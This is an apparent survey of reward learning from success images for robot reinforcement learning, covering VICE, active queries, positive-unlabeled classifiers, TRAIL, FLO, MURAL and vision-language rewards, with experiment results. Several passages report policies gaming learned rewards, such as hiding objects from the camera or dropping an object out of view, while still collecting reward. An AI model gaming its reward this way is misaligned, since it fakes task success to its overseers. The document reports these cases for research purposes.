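Suppose the highest-scoring image shows the book leaning against the front of the shelf, and the user answers "no". RAQ adds the image to the training set as a failure and retrains the classifier, which should lower the reward for that state and similar ones. RAQ has no other way to correct the mistake, since it doesn't treat visited states as negatives. VICE-RAQ already treats the state as a negative because the robot has visited it, so the answer changes nothing.

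Now suppose the image shows the book properly shelved, at an angle missing from the original examples, and the user answers "yes". In RAQ, the image joins the training set as a success. In VICE-RAQ, it joins the success examples but also remains in the buffer as a negative, so the classifier is trained on it with both labels. The positive label dominates because the set of successes is so small. With 81 success examples and 15,000 states in the buffer, a program that samples equally from each will draw the image as a positive about 185 times as often as a negative. A "yes" thus partly corrects the error VICE makes when it labels successes as failures. Similar successes that the user never sees are still labeled only as negatives.

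The rule can also miss successful outcomes. If all the original examples showed the book in the left slot, the classifier might give a low score to a book in the right slot, and the program might never show that outcome to the user for a label.

On the real robot, the user answered a question every 250 or 500 steps, or about every two and a half to five minutes. The user labeled less than 0.5% of the steps but had to be available throughout training. Singh and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method in which people compared pairs of the agent's attempts. That method needed about a thousand answers and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation and without images.

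### Results in simulation

Singh and colleagues first tested the methods on a simulated Sawyer arm whose only input was 48-by-48-pixel images. The three tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door to 45 degrees, and pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 centimeters above the table. Each task came with 10 success examples. The researchers trained every method five times per task, with different random seeds.

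VICE-RAQ gave the best results overall. On the door task, it reached a success rate of almost 100 percent across the five runs, while VICE and RAQ each succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ also clearly led on the ball task, where VICE did slightly better than RAQ. The fixed classifier and a sparse reward failed in most runs on both tasks. VICE solved the pushing task in all five runs without any queries, so the extra labels mattered most on the harder tasks.

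### Results on a real arm

For each of the three real-robot tasks (mug, cloth and book), Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success examples and tested the trained policies in ten trials. Only VICE-RAQ and RAQ used the queries listed in the table.

| Task | Queries | Steps | Training time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 6,200 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
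| Draping | 50 | 25,000 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 75 | 19,000 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials are enough to separate a policy that always works from one that never does, but too few for finer comparisons. A policy that succeeds in all ten could have a true success rate as low as about 70 percent, based on a 95 percent confidence interval. For six successes out of ten, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. VICE-RAQ's lead over VICE on the bookshelf task could therefore be partly luck.

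A larger uncertainty is whether the robot would learn equally well if it were trained again. The ten trials test a policy after training, and Singh and colleagues do not report repeated training runs on the real arm. In simulation, VICE and RAQ varied a great deal from run to run, so a score of 0 percent may reflect one bad run. VICE's failure at real pushing is especially hard to interpret because it solved simulated pushing every time. It may have needed more training, since the real run lasted only 6,200 steps, a quarter of the interval between two queries in the simulated version. VICE-RAQ's success in all three real tasks and its consistency in simulation are stronger evidence for the method than any single score in the table.

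In the bookshelf task, the robot could put the book in either of two slots, so no single goal image could define success. Averaging photographs of the two slots would not help, because the average matches neither outcome. The classifier can score both slots highly, which lets the policy choose either. The robot loses reward for each step before success, so after training it usually chose the nearer slot.

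### Learning without manual resets

In these experiments, someone still had to return the mug or book to its starting position after each attempt. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this work as well. They used a three-fingered robot hand with nine joints, and a VICE classifier supplied the task reward. The user provided 200 success images per task, which took less than an hour to collect, and answered no queries.

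Zhu and colleagues simplified the classifier further by dropping the π(a | s) term. The reward was the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which equals the log density ratio for an ideal classifier. They kept soft actor-critic, mixup and negatives from the replay buffer.

This combination failed when the hand had to learn from images without resets. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues varied the input, the reward and the resets in a simulated task of moving a loose object to a target position and angle. The table gives the approximate number of steps before the average error during training fell below a set threshold.

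| Input | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's position and angle | True reward | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Object's position and angle | VICE | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera images | True reward | 800,000 | Not reached |
| Camera images | VICE | Not reached | Not reached |

Learned rewards, images and the lack of resets each made the task harder. In the runs without resets that seemed successful, the object stayed close to its target during training, but the policies performed badly when they started from other positions. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues explain in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) that once the robot completes the task, its best behavior is to stay at the goal, so it gets little practice at reaching the goal from elsewhere.

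Staying at the goal probably also weakens a VICE reward, because the buffer fills with successes that the classifier treats as negatives. If goal states rise from 1 to 50 percent of the buffer, an ideal classifier's reward for them falls by log 50, or 3.9. But this can't be the main cause of the failure, since training with the true reward also failed with images and no resets.

To solve this problem, Zhu and colleagues added a second policy, the *perturbation controller*, which moves the object into unfamiliar positions. It alternates with the task policy, each acting for the same fixed number of steps. The controller's reward comes from *random network distillation*, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is large in states that the robot has rarely seen, so it measures novelty. Zhu and colleagues also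 trained a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers, which made learning from images easier.

In simulation, with ten runs per method, only the full system solved all three tasks: turning a valve, sliding beads along a rod and moving the loose object. An alternative that learned to return the object to chosen reset positions could handle the easier tasks, but its results on the loose object depended heavily on which positions the researchers had chosen. *REBOOT* later also used a reset policy, which it trained on demonstrations.

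On the real hand, Zhu and colleagues tested the perturbation controller without the image-compression network. Success meant turning the valve to within 15 degrees of its target or sliding every bead to within 2 centimeters. Policies trained with the controller succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while VICE alone failed from most of them. Both methods used the same kind of learned reward, so the improvement came from more varied experience. One task took 5 hours of training and the other 17, but the paper is inconsistent about which took longer. After about 20 hours, the bead policy succeeded in more than 80 percent of test attempts, compared with 10 percent for random movements.

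The robot trained overnight with nobody present. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were fairly simple and the workspace small. The real-world tasks also suited unattended training, because beads on a rod and a valve that turns in place cannot fall out of the hand's reach. Zhu and colleagues tested the loose object only in simulation, inside a 30-centimeter box.

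## 2019–2020: treating the agent's states as unlabeled instead of negative

VICE and its successors label every state the agent visits as a failure, which does more harm as the policy improves and more of those states are successes.

Suppose the agent's successes look just like the user's success examples, and its failures look different. Let η be the share of successes in the replay buffer. A success state is then 1/η times as common among the examples as in the buffer. An ideal classifier that weights the two sets equally gives that state a score of 1 / (1 + η).

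| Successes in the buffer | Score of a success state | Log-odds reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

When all of the agent's states are labeled negative, the reward for success falls as the agent succeeds more often. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) proposed treating these states as unlabeled instead, as an unsorted mixture of successes and failures. Training a classifier from known positives and such a mixture is called *positive-unlabeled (PU) learning*, and the fraction of successes in the mixture, η, is called the *class prior*.

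### Discriminator overfitting

The shrinking reward might be tolerable by itself, because an ideal classifier still scores every failure at 0. Real networks, trained on a limited number of examples, have a more serious problem.

The training loss is low when the classifier separates the success examples from the buffer well. If 1 percent of the buffer consists of successes, the ideal classifier's loss is 0.06. At 40 percent it is 0.84, because the outcome alone no longer separates the two sets well. But a network can bring the loss close to zero if it finds another difference, such as the lighting or the position of an unrelated object. The better the policy becomes, the more such details can reduce the loss.

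This is *discriminator overfitting*. The classifier learns to recognize the user's particular images instead of success, and the agent gets a low reward whatever it does. Newer systems still have this problem. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes discriminators that perfectly separate the examples from the policy's own data and so give the policy uninformative rewards. The basic design has also spread to language models, where *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to distinguish reference answers from the current policy's answers.

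### A loss without labeled failures

Call the success examples P, the whole buffer U, and the failures in the buffer N. Two averages measure the classifier's mistakes:

- R₁(P) is the average of −log D(s) over the success examples. It is large if they get low scores.
- R₀(X) is the average of −log(1 − D(s)) over any set X. It is large if the states in X get high scores.

If someone had sorted the buffer, the classifier could minimize η · R₁(P) + (1 − η) · R₀(N). Nobody has, so R₀(N) is unknown. But the buffer is a mixture of successes and failures, and its average is a mixture in the same proportions:

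R₀(U) = η · R₀(P) + (1 − η) · R₀(N)

Rearranging gives the unknown term from known ones:

(1 − η) · R₀(N) = R₀(U) − η · R₀(P)

The PU loss is therefore

η · R₁(P) + R₀(U) − η · R₀(P)

The middle term penalizes high scores everywhere in the buffer, as VICE does. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on successes. This works only if the agent's successes have the same distribution as the user's examples, since P represents both.

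Minimizing the loss separately for each state gives

D(s) = η · p(s | e = 1) / u(s)

where u(s) is the distribution of states in the buffer. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(e = 1 | s), the unknown reward in example-based control. In the example with 40 percent successes, a success state is 2.5 times as common among the examples as in the buffer, so its score is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The score stays at 1 as the policy improves, provided that η keeps up with the true share.

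### Keeping the estimate above zero

R₀(N) is an average of non-negative numbers, so R₀(U) − η · R₀(P) should not be negative either. But it can be negative when examples are limited and the network is flexible.

Suppose η is 0.4 and the network has memorized the user's examples. It scores them at 0.999 and everything in the buffer, including the agent's own successes, at 0.01. Then R₀(P) is 6.91, R₀(U) is 0.01, and the estimate is 0.01 − 0.4 × 6.91 = −2.75. A network that scored every success at 0.999 and every failure at 0 would have an estimate of exactly 0. Training would therefore favor the network that memorized the examples over the one that can recognize success.

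Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The training loss kept falling and went below zero. At first, the network did better on test data than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels, but it ended up worse.

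Their correction replaces the estimate with zero whenever it is negative:

η · R₁(P) + max( 0, R₀(U) − η · R₀(P) )

The program checks the estimate on each small batch of data. If the estimate is above zero, or only slightly below, the program takes an ordinary training step. Otherwise, it takes a step that raises the estimate, which partly undoes the memorization. In the digit experiment, the corrected network had the lowest test loss of the three. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) still uses the correction, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) repeats the warning that the uncorrected estimate can fall far below zero.

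The correction does not remove the need to know η. If successes really make up 40 percent of the buffer, the assumed value has the following effect on an ideal classifier:

| Assumed η | Score of a success | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (too low) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 (too high) | close to 1 | not held down |

If η is too low, the loss still treats some successes as failures. At η = 0.2, the score is lower than the 0.71 from an ordinary classifier. If η is too high, the last term subtracts more than the penalty on successes, and the excess can offset the penalty on failures. If successes score 0.99, for instance, failures could score up to 0.90 without adding anything to the corrected loss.

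### Xu and Denil's experiments

Xu and Denil tested the corrected loss in adversarial imitation on three simulated tasks. In *walker*, a two-legged figure must walk forward. In *lifting*, a robot arm must pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray that also holds three blocks. In *stacking*, the arm must put a red block on a blue one. The classifiers received camera images, while the policies received exact measurements such as joint positions, so that differences in performance would come mainly from the reward.

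The positives came from expert policies trained on the true reward, with 50 trajectories each for walker and lifting and 200 for stacking. They were drawn from entire demonstrations, so an image of the arm still reaching for the banana counted as a positive. The experiments support PU learning as a remedy for discriminator overfitting, but they do not test it with positives limited to states in which the task was done.

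The baseline was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard method that treats the agent's states as negatives. Xu and Denil ran it with and without *data augmentation*, which randomly crops, flips and recolors the images to make memorization harder. They ran each method five times per task.

All methods came close to the expert on walker. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the beginning and learned nothing useful. With augmentation it learned, but the PU version learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version did much better but did not reach the best possible performance.

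To check that overfitting caused the difference, Xu and Denil tested the lifting classifiers on expert demonstrations they had kept out of training. As training continued, GAIL's classifier still labeled its training demonstrations as successes but labeled fewer and fewer of the held-out ones as successes. The PU classifier labeled both sets correctly throughout. Both classifiers recognized held-out failures, so testing on failures alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

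The share of the buffer that the PU classifier labeled as success rose during training and ended near 0.5, the assumed class prior. Xu and Denil present this as a sign that the classifier was working, but it is weak evidence because the loss pushes that share toward the assumed value.

They also varied η on lifting. The classifier labeled nearly everything a failure when η was low and a success when it was high, much as in the table above. At 0.5, it classified both held-out demonstrations and held-out failures correctly, and the policy performed best. But the best value depended on the task and the number of demonstrations. The main experiments used 0.25 for walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking, all found by search. Such a search needs an independent measure of success, which a user who relies on a learned reward may not have.

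A value of 0.5 would probably be too high for success examples. Lifting episodes lasted 400 steps, so if a perfect policy lifted the object at step 300 and held it until the end, only a quarter of its states would show a completed task. If the positives were demonstration states instead, all 400 states could count as positive.

Xu and Denil also tested the classifier in a setting where an irrelevant feature, block shape, distinguished the demonstrations from the agent's images. The unrelated blocks on the tray were 5-centimeter cubes in the demonstrations but longer, thinner blocks in the agent's environment. The PU version still outperformed GAIL. A classifier that relied on block shape would score all the examples near 1 and the whole buffer near 0, which would drive the estimate below zero and trigger the correction. The correction forces the classifier to label some of the agent's states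 as successes, but Xu and Denil acknowledge that which states it labels this way depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

The same loss can also keep an agent from exploiting a fixed reward model trained on states with known rewards. A positive-unlabeled (PU) classifier learned to recognize states similar to the training data, and the agent received the model's reward only if the classifier's score was above 0.5. Without this check, one lifting policy earned high reward after dropping the object, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view, and a stacking policy hid all the objects from the camera. With the check, the lifting policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. When an ordinary classifier replaced the PU classifier, it overfitted and withheld too much reward. The same check could also work for a fixed success classifier.

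### Removing irrelevant features instead

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) addressed the same overfitting by restricting what the classifier can learn from the images. Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each demonstration and each agent episode. Neither the expert nor the agent has done much of the task by then, so any difference between the two sets of frames is probably irrelevant. Whenever the classifier labels at least half of these early frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the training objective for them, so that the classifier unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart.

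TRAIL also ends an episode early when the classifier's score stays above the median of the episode's scores so far for ten steps in a row. This keeps most successes out of the buffer. Early stopping tries to prevent the rise in η that PU learning corrects for.

The researchers collected 100 human demonstrations for each of several simulated tasks. On four of them, including stacking and inserting a block, TRAIL performed as well as the human demonstrators. GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion.

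In a block-lifting task with two irrelevant blocks added to the scene, the ordinary classifier memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations near 1 but 25 new ones below 0.5. GAIL did much better when the agent's training episodes started from the demonstrated positions, which made memorizing them useless. In the ordinary version of the task, TRAIL's reward reached about 180 out of a possible 200, compared with 30 for GAIL with early stopping. Without data augmentation, TRAIL's reward was only about 10.

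TRAIL does not require a value for η, but it needs images taken before anyone has started the task. Demonstrations include such frames but success examples do not, so the user would also have to photograph the scene before the task, with the same camera and in the same conditions. Żołna and colleagues also got good results with frames from a randomly acting policy, but these had to come from both the expert's setting and the agent's. Xu and Denil adopted the TRAIL paper's data augmentation but did not compare their method with TRAIL.

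Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) independently compared PU learning with other remedies in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, with mixed results. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. Of seven ways to restrain the discriminator, *spectral normalization*, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, worked best overall. The PU loss did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations, but it was sensitive to the classifier's learning rate. Kiryo and colleagues' correction improved results on the locomotion tasks but made them considerably worse on the robot-hand tasks.

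These discriminators worked from numerical measurements, which contain fewer irrelevant details than images. In Żołna and colleagues' image-based tasks, spectral normalization helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when there were extra blocks. The result for human demonstrations is more encouraging for PU learning, since people usually supply success examples too. But people make mistakes, and the PU loss assumes that every positive is correct. For this reason, *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) reverses the roles and treats the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture.

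### A class prior that changes during training

Xu and Denil point out that η should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed during each run. A fixed value of 0.5 is too high early on, when almost every state is a failure, so the loss does little to keep the scores of failures low. It becomes too low once successes fill more than half the buffer. If successes fill the whole buffer, their ideal score is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, the same as with an ordinary classifier.

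Raising η on a schedule, an obvious fix, has not clearly worked. In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied the PU loss to image generation and compared four settings of η on pictures of cats. A fixed value of 0.5 started worst and fluctuated a lot but finished best, ahead of a smooth rise from 0.1 to 0.7. A faster rise had the worst average results. The schedules depended on the number of training steps rather than the quality of the images, so η could easily have been wrong at any given moment.

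Later imitation methods mostly kept η fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) set it to 0.5 throughout. Orsini and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7, and found 0.7 worked well on most tasks. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) used the PU loss only to train a first classifier, then used the lowest-scoring trajectories as negatives for a second, ordinary classifier, which made the results less sensitive to η. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning* (2024) also picked out reliable negatives from the policy's data, to learn which states a robot must avoid.

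Researchers outside robotics have developed ways to estimate η from the data. *Best bin estimation*, from *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), divides the fraction of unlabeled items that score above a threshold by the fraction of held-out positives that do. If 36 percent of the buffer and 90 percent of the held-out success examples score above it, the ratio is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4. Failures above the threshold make the ratio too high, so the method looks for the threshold with the lowest ratio, avoiding thresholds that leave too few samples for a reliable estimate. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to set the class prior.

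Other papers address a changing class prior. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2021) trains a density-ratio model without η and uses η only when classifying. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates η directly for a new unlabeled sample whose share of positives may differ from that of the original data. In principle, a robot could apply either method each time its buffer changed.

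But robots may violate an assumption behind these estimates. In the earlier bookshelf example, 60 percent of the user's images show the book in the left slot and 40 percent in the right, while the trained robot uses the left slot 60 percent of the time and the right slot 2 percent. The true η is 0.62. But the classifier scores the right slot higher, and a threshold that only the right slot passes gives a ratio of 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. Best bin estimation would choose this value, and the PU classifier would then score the left slot, a complete success, at 0.05.

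A user who is available during training could estimate η more directly by labeling a random sample of the buffer. If 40 of 100 sampled states were successes, the true share would probably lie between 30 and 50 percent. The answers collected by VICE-RAQ can't be used for this estimate because they cover only the highest-scoring states. Labeling a random sample would also give roughly the right η in the bookshelf example, but the PU loss would still assume that the robot uses the two slots in the same proportions as in the user's images.

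## 2018–2021: classifiers learned from a handful of examples

Most of the methods described so far trained a separate classifier for each task, using anywhere from 80 to 10,000 success examples. Collecting that many images per task is a lot of work for someone who wants a robot to do dozens of tasks. Active queries let the user start with fewer, but someone has to stay to answer them. In 2018, Xie and colleagues set out to reduce the number of images needed to five.

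### Why five images are too few

A photograph of a finished task also shows the robot's arm, the lighting and whatever else is on the table. Suppose an image has 100 irrelevant features, such as whether the arm is on the left or the right, and each takes one of two values at random. With five examples, the chance that a feature has the same value in all of them is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 1 in 16, so about six of the 100 will match by accident. A classifier that checks only those six features would accept all five examples and reject 63 out of 64 failures, but it would also reject 63 out of 64 new successes. With 80 examples, it is practically impossible for a feature to match in all of them by accident.

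*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested a video classifier fine-tuned on ten expert demonstrations. The ends of the demonstrations were the successes, and earlier moments or moments from other tasks were the failures. The classifier learned what the demonstrations looked like and badly misjudged the policy's own attempts, which were more varied and less tidy. Training on its rewards made the policy worse on every set of tasks. A general vision-language model that had seen no examples of the tasks gave much better rewards.

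Ten examples of successful outcomes were enough for VICE to learn to push a simulated mug, probably because a simulator repeats the same background and lighting, which leaves fewer accidental cues for the classifier to pick up.

A second difficulty is that the classifier may not give a useful reward in states far from the examples, and more examples would not fix this. *MURAL* shows this in a maze where the agent starts at the top left and has to zigzag to the bottom right. The classifier is trained on failures near the start and successes at the end. It can put the boundary anywhere in the unexplored middle and still classify all its data correctly, so the agent may get the same flat reward that VICE can give early in training.

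Smoothing the classifier, for example with mixup, makes its score rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, even where walls block the way. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) explains that the agent then earns a high reward on the wrong side of the last wall and stays there.

### Learning from other tasks what to look for

Xie and colleagues observed that many tasks resemble one another. When a robot arm arranges objects on a table, for example, the objects' relative positions matter but the arm's position does not, whatever the objects are. A network could learn this from many arrangement tasks and then need only a few images to identify the arrangement a user wants. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

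The method, few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), needs success and failure images for many training tasks. In each round, the program picks one of these tasks and does two things:

1. It takes five success images and adjusts the network's weights θ to score them higher.
2. It tests the adjusted weights θ′ on other images from the same task, both successes and failures, and changes the original weights θ to reduce the errors.

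In symbols, the inner update in step 1 is

θ′ = θ − α · ∇ Σ L(1, f(o; θ)), summing over the five success images

and the outer loss in step 2 is

Σ L(y, f(o; θ′)), summing over the other images

Here f(o; θ) is the network's score for image o, α is a step size, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The loss L is −log f for a success and −log(1 − f) for a failure. A new task uses only step 1, so its user doesn't have to supply examples of failure.

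In step 1, the easiest way to raise the scores of five images is to raise the score of every image. Step 2 penalizes this by favoring starting weights from which the same small adjustment raises the scores of new successes and leaves failures low.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose that step 1 changes only the network's last layer, which multiplies an image's features φ(o) by weights w and adds up the results. After one step, the log-odds of success for a new image are

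w · φ(o) + α · Σ (1 − p_k) · [ φ(o_k) · φ(o) ]

where o_k is one of the five examples and p_k is its score before the step. The product in brackets measures how similar the new image's features are to the example's. If every image starts with log-odds of −3, a score of about 0.05, and α is 1, then an image with a similarity of 1 to each example ends up at 0.85. An image with a similarity of 0.2 ends up at 0.11. Step 2 shapes the features themselves, so that two pictures of a fork to the right of a plate come out as similar even if the arm has moved. FLO adjusts more than the last layer, but the aim is the same.

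The new task therefore has to depend on the same kinds of features as the training tasks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that meta-learning is unlikely to help if each task involves a completely different visual concept. It could even hurt performance, because a network that has learned to ignore the arm would be useless for judging whether the arm has returned to its resting position.

Learning from the five images also requires thousands of others. For the arrangement tasks, Xie and colleagues photographed objects in many positions and labeled the pictures for 122 tasks, with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. They used 5,490 pictures in total, some of them for several tasks. At the 80 success examples per task that Singh and colleagues used on their real robot, 5,490 pictures would cover 68 tasks without meta-learning, so collecting that many for meta-learning makes sense only if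 many related tasks follow.

### How well FLO worked

Xie and colleagues compared FLO with two simpler rewards based on the distance to the nearest of the five examples. One measured the distance pixel by pixel, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

| Simulated test | FLO | Pixel distance | Autoencoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
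| Rope shaping, median error | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 3D navigation, success rate | 77.8% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

In the rope test, a gripper had to bend a string of pearls into each of 30 new shapes. A reward computed from the pearls' true positions reached an error of 0.16, so FLO closed most of the gap. In the navigation test, an agent had to walk up to a particular object in a room, and a person judged its 45 attempts. This was the easier test of generalization because the target objects had appeared in the training tasks, though in other combinations.

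In 20 tasks, a real Sawyer arm then had to arrange pairs of objects that the classifier had never seen. The robot predicted what the camera would show after various movements and chose the movements whose predicted images the classifier scored best. It succeeded substantially more often with FLO than with the distance measures, which mostly compared arm positions. With those measures, the robot tended to move its arm to the position shown in the example picture and leave the objects alone.

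About half of FLO's failures on single arrangements came from planning rather than the classifier. Xie and colleagues estimate that the planner could handle at least 85 percent of the tasks if given a suitable measure of success, which implies that the robot completed roughly 70 percent with FLO. Unfamiliar objects elsewhere on the table were the most common cause of failure, even though about a third of the training pictures contained such distractions.

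These experiments don't compare FLO with a classifier trained from scratch on the same five images, or with one trained on all the earlier tasks and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. They show that FLO beats simple distance measures, but not how much of the gain comes from meta-learning.

FLO also freezes its classifier before policy learning. In most of the rope tasks where the policy did badly, it had earned a high reward by exploiting the classifier's errors. Xie and colleagues suggested retraining the classifier on states the policy visits, as VICE does.

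### Staying uncertain about unvisited states

FLO gives no reward below its confidence threshold, so an agent that starts far from success still has to find it by chance. *MURAL* uses a classifier whose score remains near 0.5 wherever it has little data. The technique is *conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (CNML). To score a state s, the program goes through three steps:

1. It adds s to the training data as a success, fits the classifier, and records p₁, the probability of success that the classifier now gives s.
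2. It adds s as a failure instead, fits the classifier again, and records p₀, the probability of failure that it now gives s.
3. It sets the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

Far from all the data, the classifier can fit either label without misfitting other examples. If p₁ and p₀ are both 0.95, the reward is 0.5. Among many failures, a success label is hard to fit, so p₁ might be 0.1 and p₀ 0.98, which gives a reward of 0.09. Near the success examples, a failure label is harder to fit, so p₁ might be 0.9 and p₀ 0.4, which gives a reward of 0.69.

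The reward has an exact formula if the classifier has a separate parameter for every state, so that nothing it learns about one state affects another. Suppose a state appears G times among the success examples and N times among the agent's visits, which count as failures. The best-fitting probability of success is the share of successes, G / (G + N). One more success changes this to

p₁ = (G + 1) / (G + N + 1)

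One more failure makes the probability of failure

p₀ = (N + 1) / (G + N + 1)

The two add up to (G + N + 2) / (G + N + 1), so the reward is

r(s) = (G + 1) / (G + N + 2)

For a state that is not among the success examples, G is 0 and the reward is 1 / (N + 2).

| Visits N | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ordinary classifier assigns a state zero probability of success after a single visit. Under CNML, an agent that has visited one corridor 98 times and another 8 times receives ten times as much reward in the less visited one. That reward shrinks with more visits, which makes the next unexplored corridor more attractive. Other exploration methods add a separate bonus based on visit counts, but with CNML the bonus comes from the classifier itself.

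The formula also shows that CNML does not prevent the shrinking reward seen in VICE. A state with ten success examples scores 11/12, or 0.92, before the agent reaches it. After ten visits it scores 11/22, or 0.5, the same as a state with no visits and no success examples. *MURAL* trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states, which limits the drop, but an agent that has mastered the task could still briefly earn as much reward by going to unvisited states.

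Because a neural network generalizes, it scores states that resemble the success examples higher than equally unfamiliar states that do not. A reward based only on visit counts would send the agent everywhere. In a task where a robot arm has to pick up a ball, *MURAL* gave higher rewards to heights closer to the target before the robot had ever lifted the ball that far.

### Making the repeated fitting affordable

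CNML needs two complete training runs for every state it scores. On *MURAL*'s tasks, this took 15 to 21 seconds per state. One round of 1,000 steps in the maze would have taken more than four hours, and training a single agent would have taken over a month, according to Robohub.

But these training runs are almost identical, since their datasets differ by only one point. *MURAL* therefore uses the same kind of meta-learning as FLO, but with different training tasks. The program makes 2N tasks from N states, adding each state to the data once as a success and once as a failure. Meta-learning finds starting weights from which a single gradient step comes close to solving any of these tasks. To score a state, the program takes one step for each label and normalizes the results. This takes about 0.009 seconds, which is 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than full training. A round in the maze takes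 39 seconds, compared with 24 for an ordinary classifier.

One added state has little influence among 2,048 others, so the program includes it in every batch, at a reduced weight. It also gives nearby states more weight than distant ones. The weight at distance d is exp(−2.3 · d / λ), which falls to 0.1 when d equals λ. The researchers tuned λ for each task.

This weighting assumes that the distance between two states reflects how similar they are. It usually does for coordinates and joint angles, which *MURAL* used as input, but much less so for raw pixels. With images, a change in lighting could also make a familiar state look new and push its score back toward 0.5. In the robot-hand task, the classifier received only the object's position.

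### MURAL against VICE and other baselines

*MURAL*'s experiments used 150 success examples per task, so they test exploration more than learning from very few examples. The seven simulated tasks were two mazes, three tasks for a Sawyer arm (pushing, picking up a ball and opening a door), a four-legged robot in a maze, and a hand that had to reposition an object.

The baselines included VICE, VICE with a novelty bonus, general exploration methods that ignore the task, and a method that learns how many steps separate a state from the goal. The researchers also trained soft actor-critic on a sparse reward and on the straight-line distance to the goal. They ran each method five times per task.

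*MURAL* outperformed the earlier goal-reaching and exploration methods on all seven tasks and did at least as well as a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. In the maze, VICE got stuck behind a wall close to the goal, while *MURAL* went around it without searching everywhere. By the end of training, *MURAL* had visited about 70 percent of the maze.

Novelty alone does not explain *MURAL*'s advantage. When the researchers removed the success examples from the CNML data and added the resulting score to an ordinary classifier's reward, the method did poorly. They also shuffled the maze's coordinates so that neighboring cells no longer had similar numbers. Unlike VICE, *MURAL* still solved the maze in most runs, but it did better with the true coordinates. It therefore works best when states that look alike are also only a few actions apart. All the experiments were in simulation,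 and the researchers left real robots to future work.

### Pretrained models and a few reference images

FLO had to learn from 122 tasks that the arm's position is irrelevant. A *vision-language model*, which answers written questions about images, has already learned a lot about objects from internet data, so it might need less help with each new task.

Retraining such a model can still take many images. *AutoEval* (2025) used about 1,000 labeled images per scene to fine-tune one as a success classifier, with a target of more than 95 percent accuracy. When a classifier fell short, the researchers collected the images it had misjudged and trained it again. *ProcVLM* (2026) uses one successful demonstration to adapt a model already trained to estimate progress on robot tasks.

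Another option is to leave the model unchanged and put the examples in the question. *RM-VLM* (2026) does this with one image in which a statement about the scene is true and one in which it is false. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a faucet-turning task. With only a written description, the model classified 42 percent of 20 test images correctly. With a picture of the starting state and one of the finished state, it classified all 20 correctly.

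This worked only when the arm was in nearly the same pose as in the reference picture. On 20 other images with different poses, the model answered "success" for 20 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, so its answers carried no information about the faucet. Unlike most of the prompts Liu and colleagues list, the one for the faucet tasks does not tell the model to ignore the arm, which may have contributed to the errors.

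The solution was to ask about only one image per attempt, the one most similar to a reference picture. A video generator, fine-tuned on three to five expert videos, produces new reference pictures for each starting position. The reward also includes a bonus for following the generated video. Policies trained this way outperformed those trained with five other vision-language reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. However, the method needs complete videos, not just a few success images.

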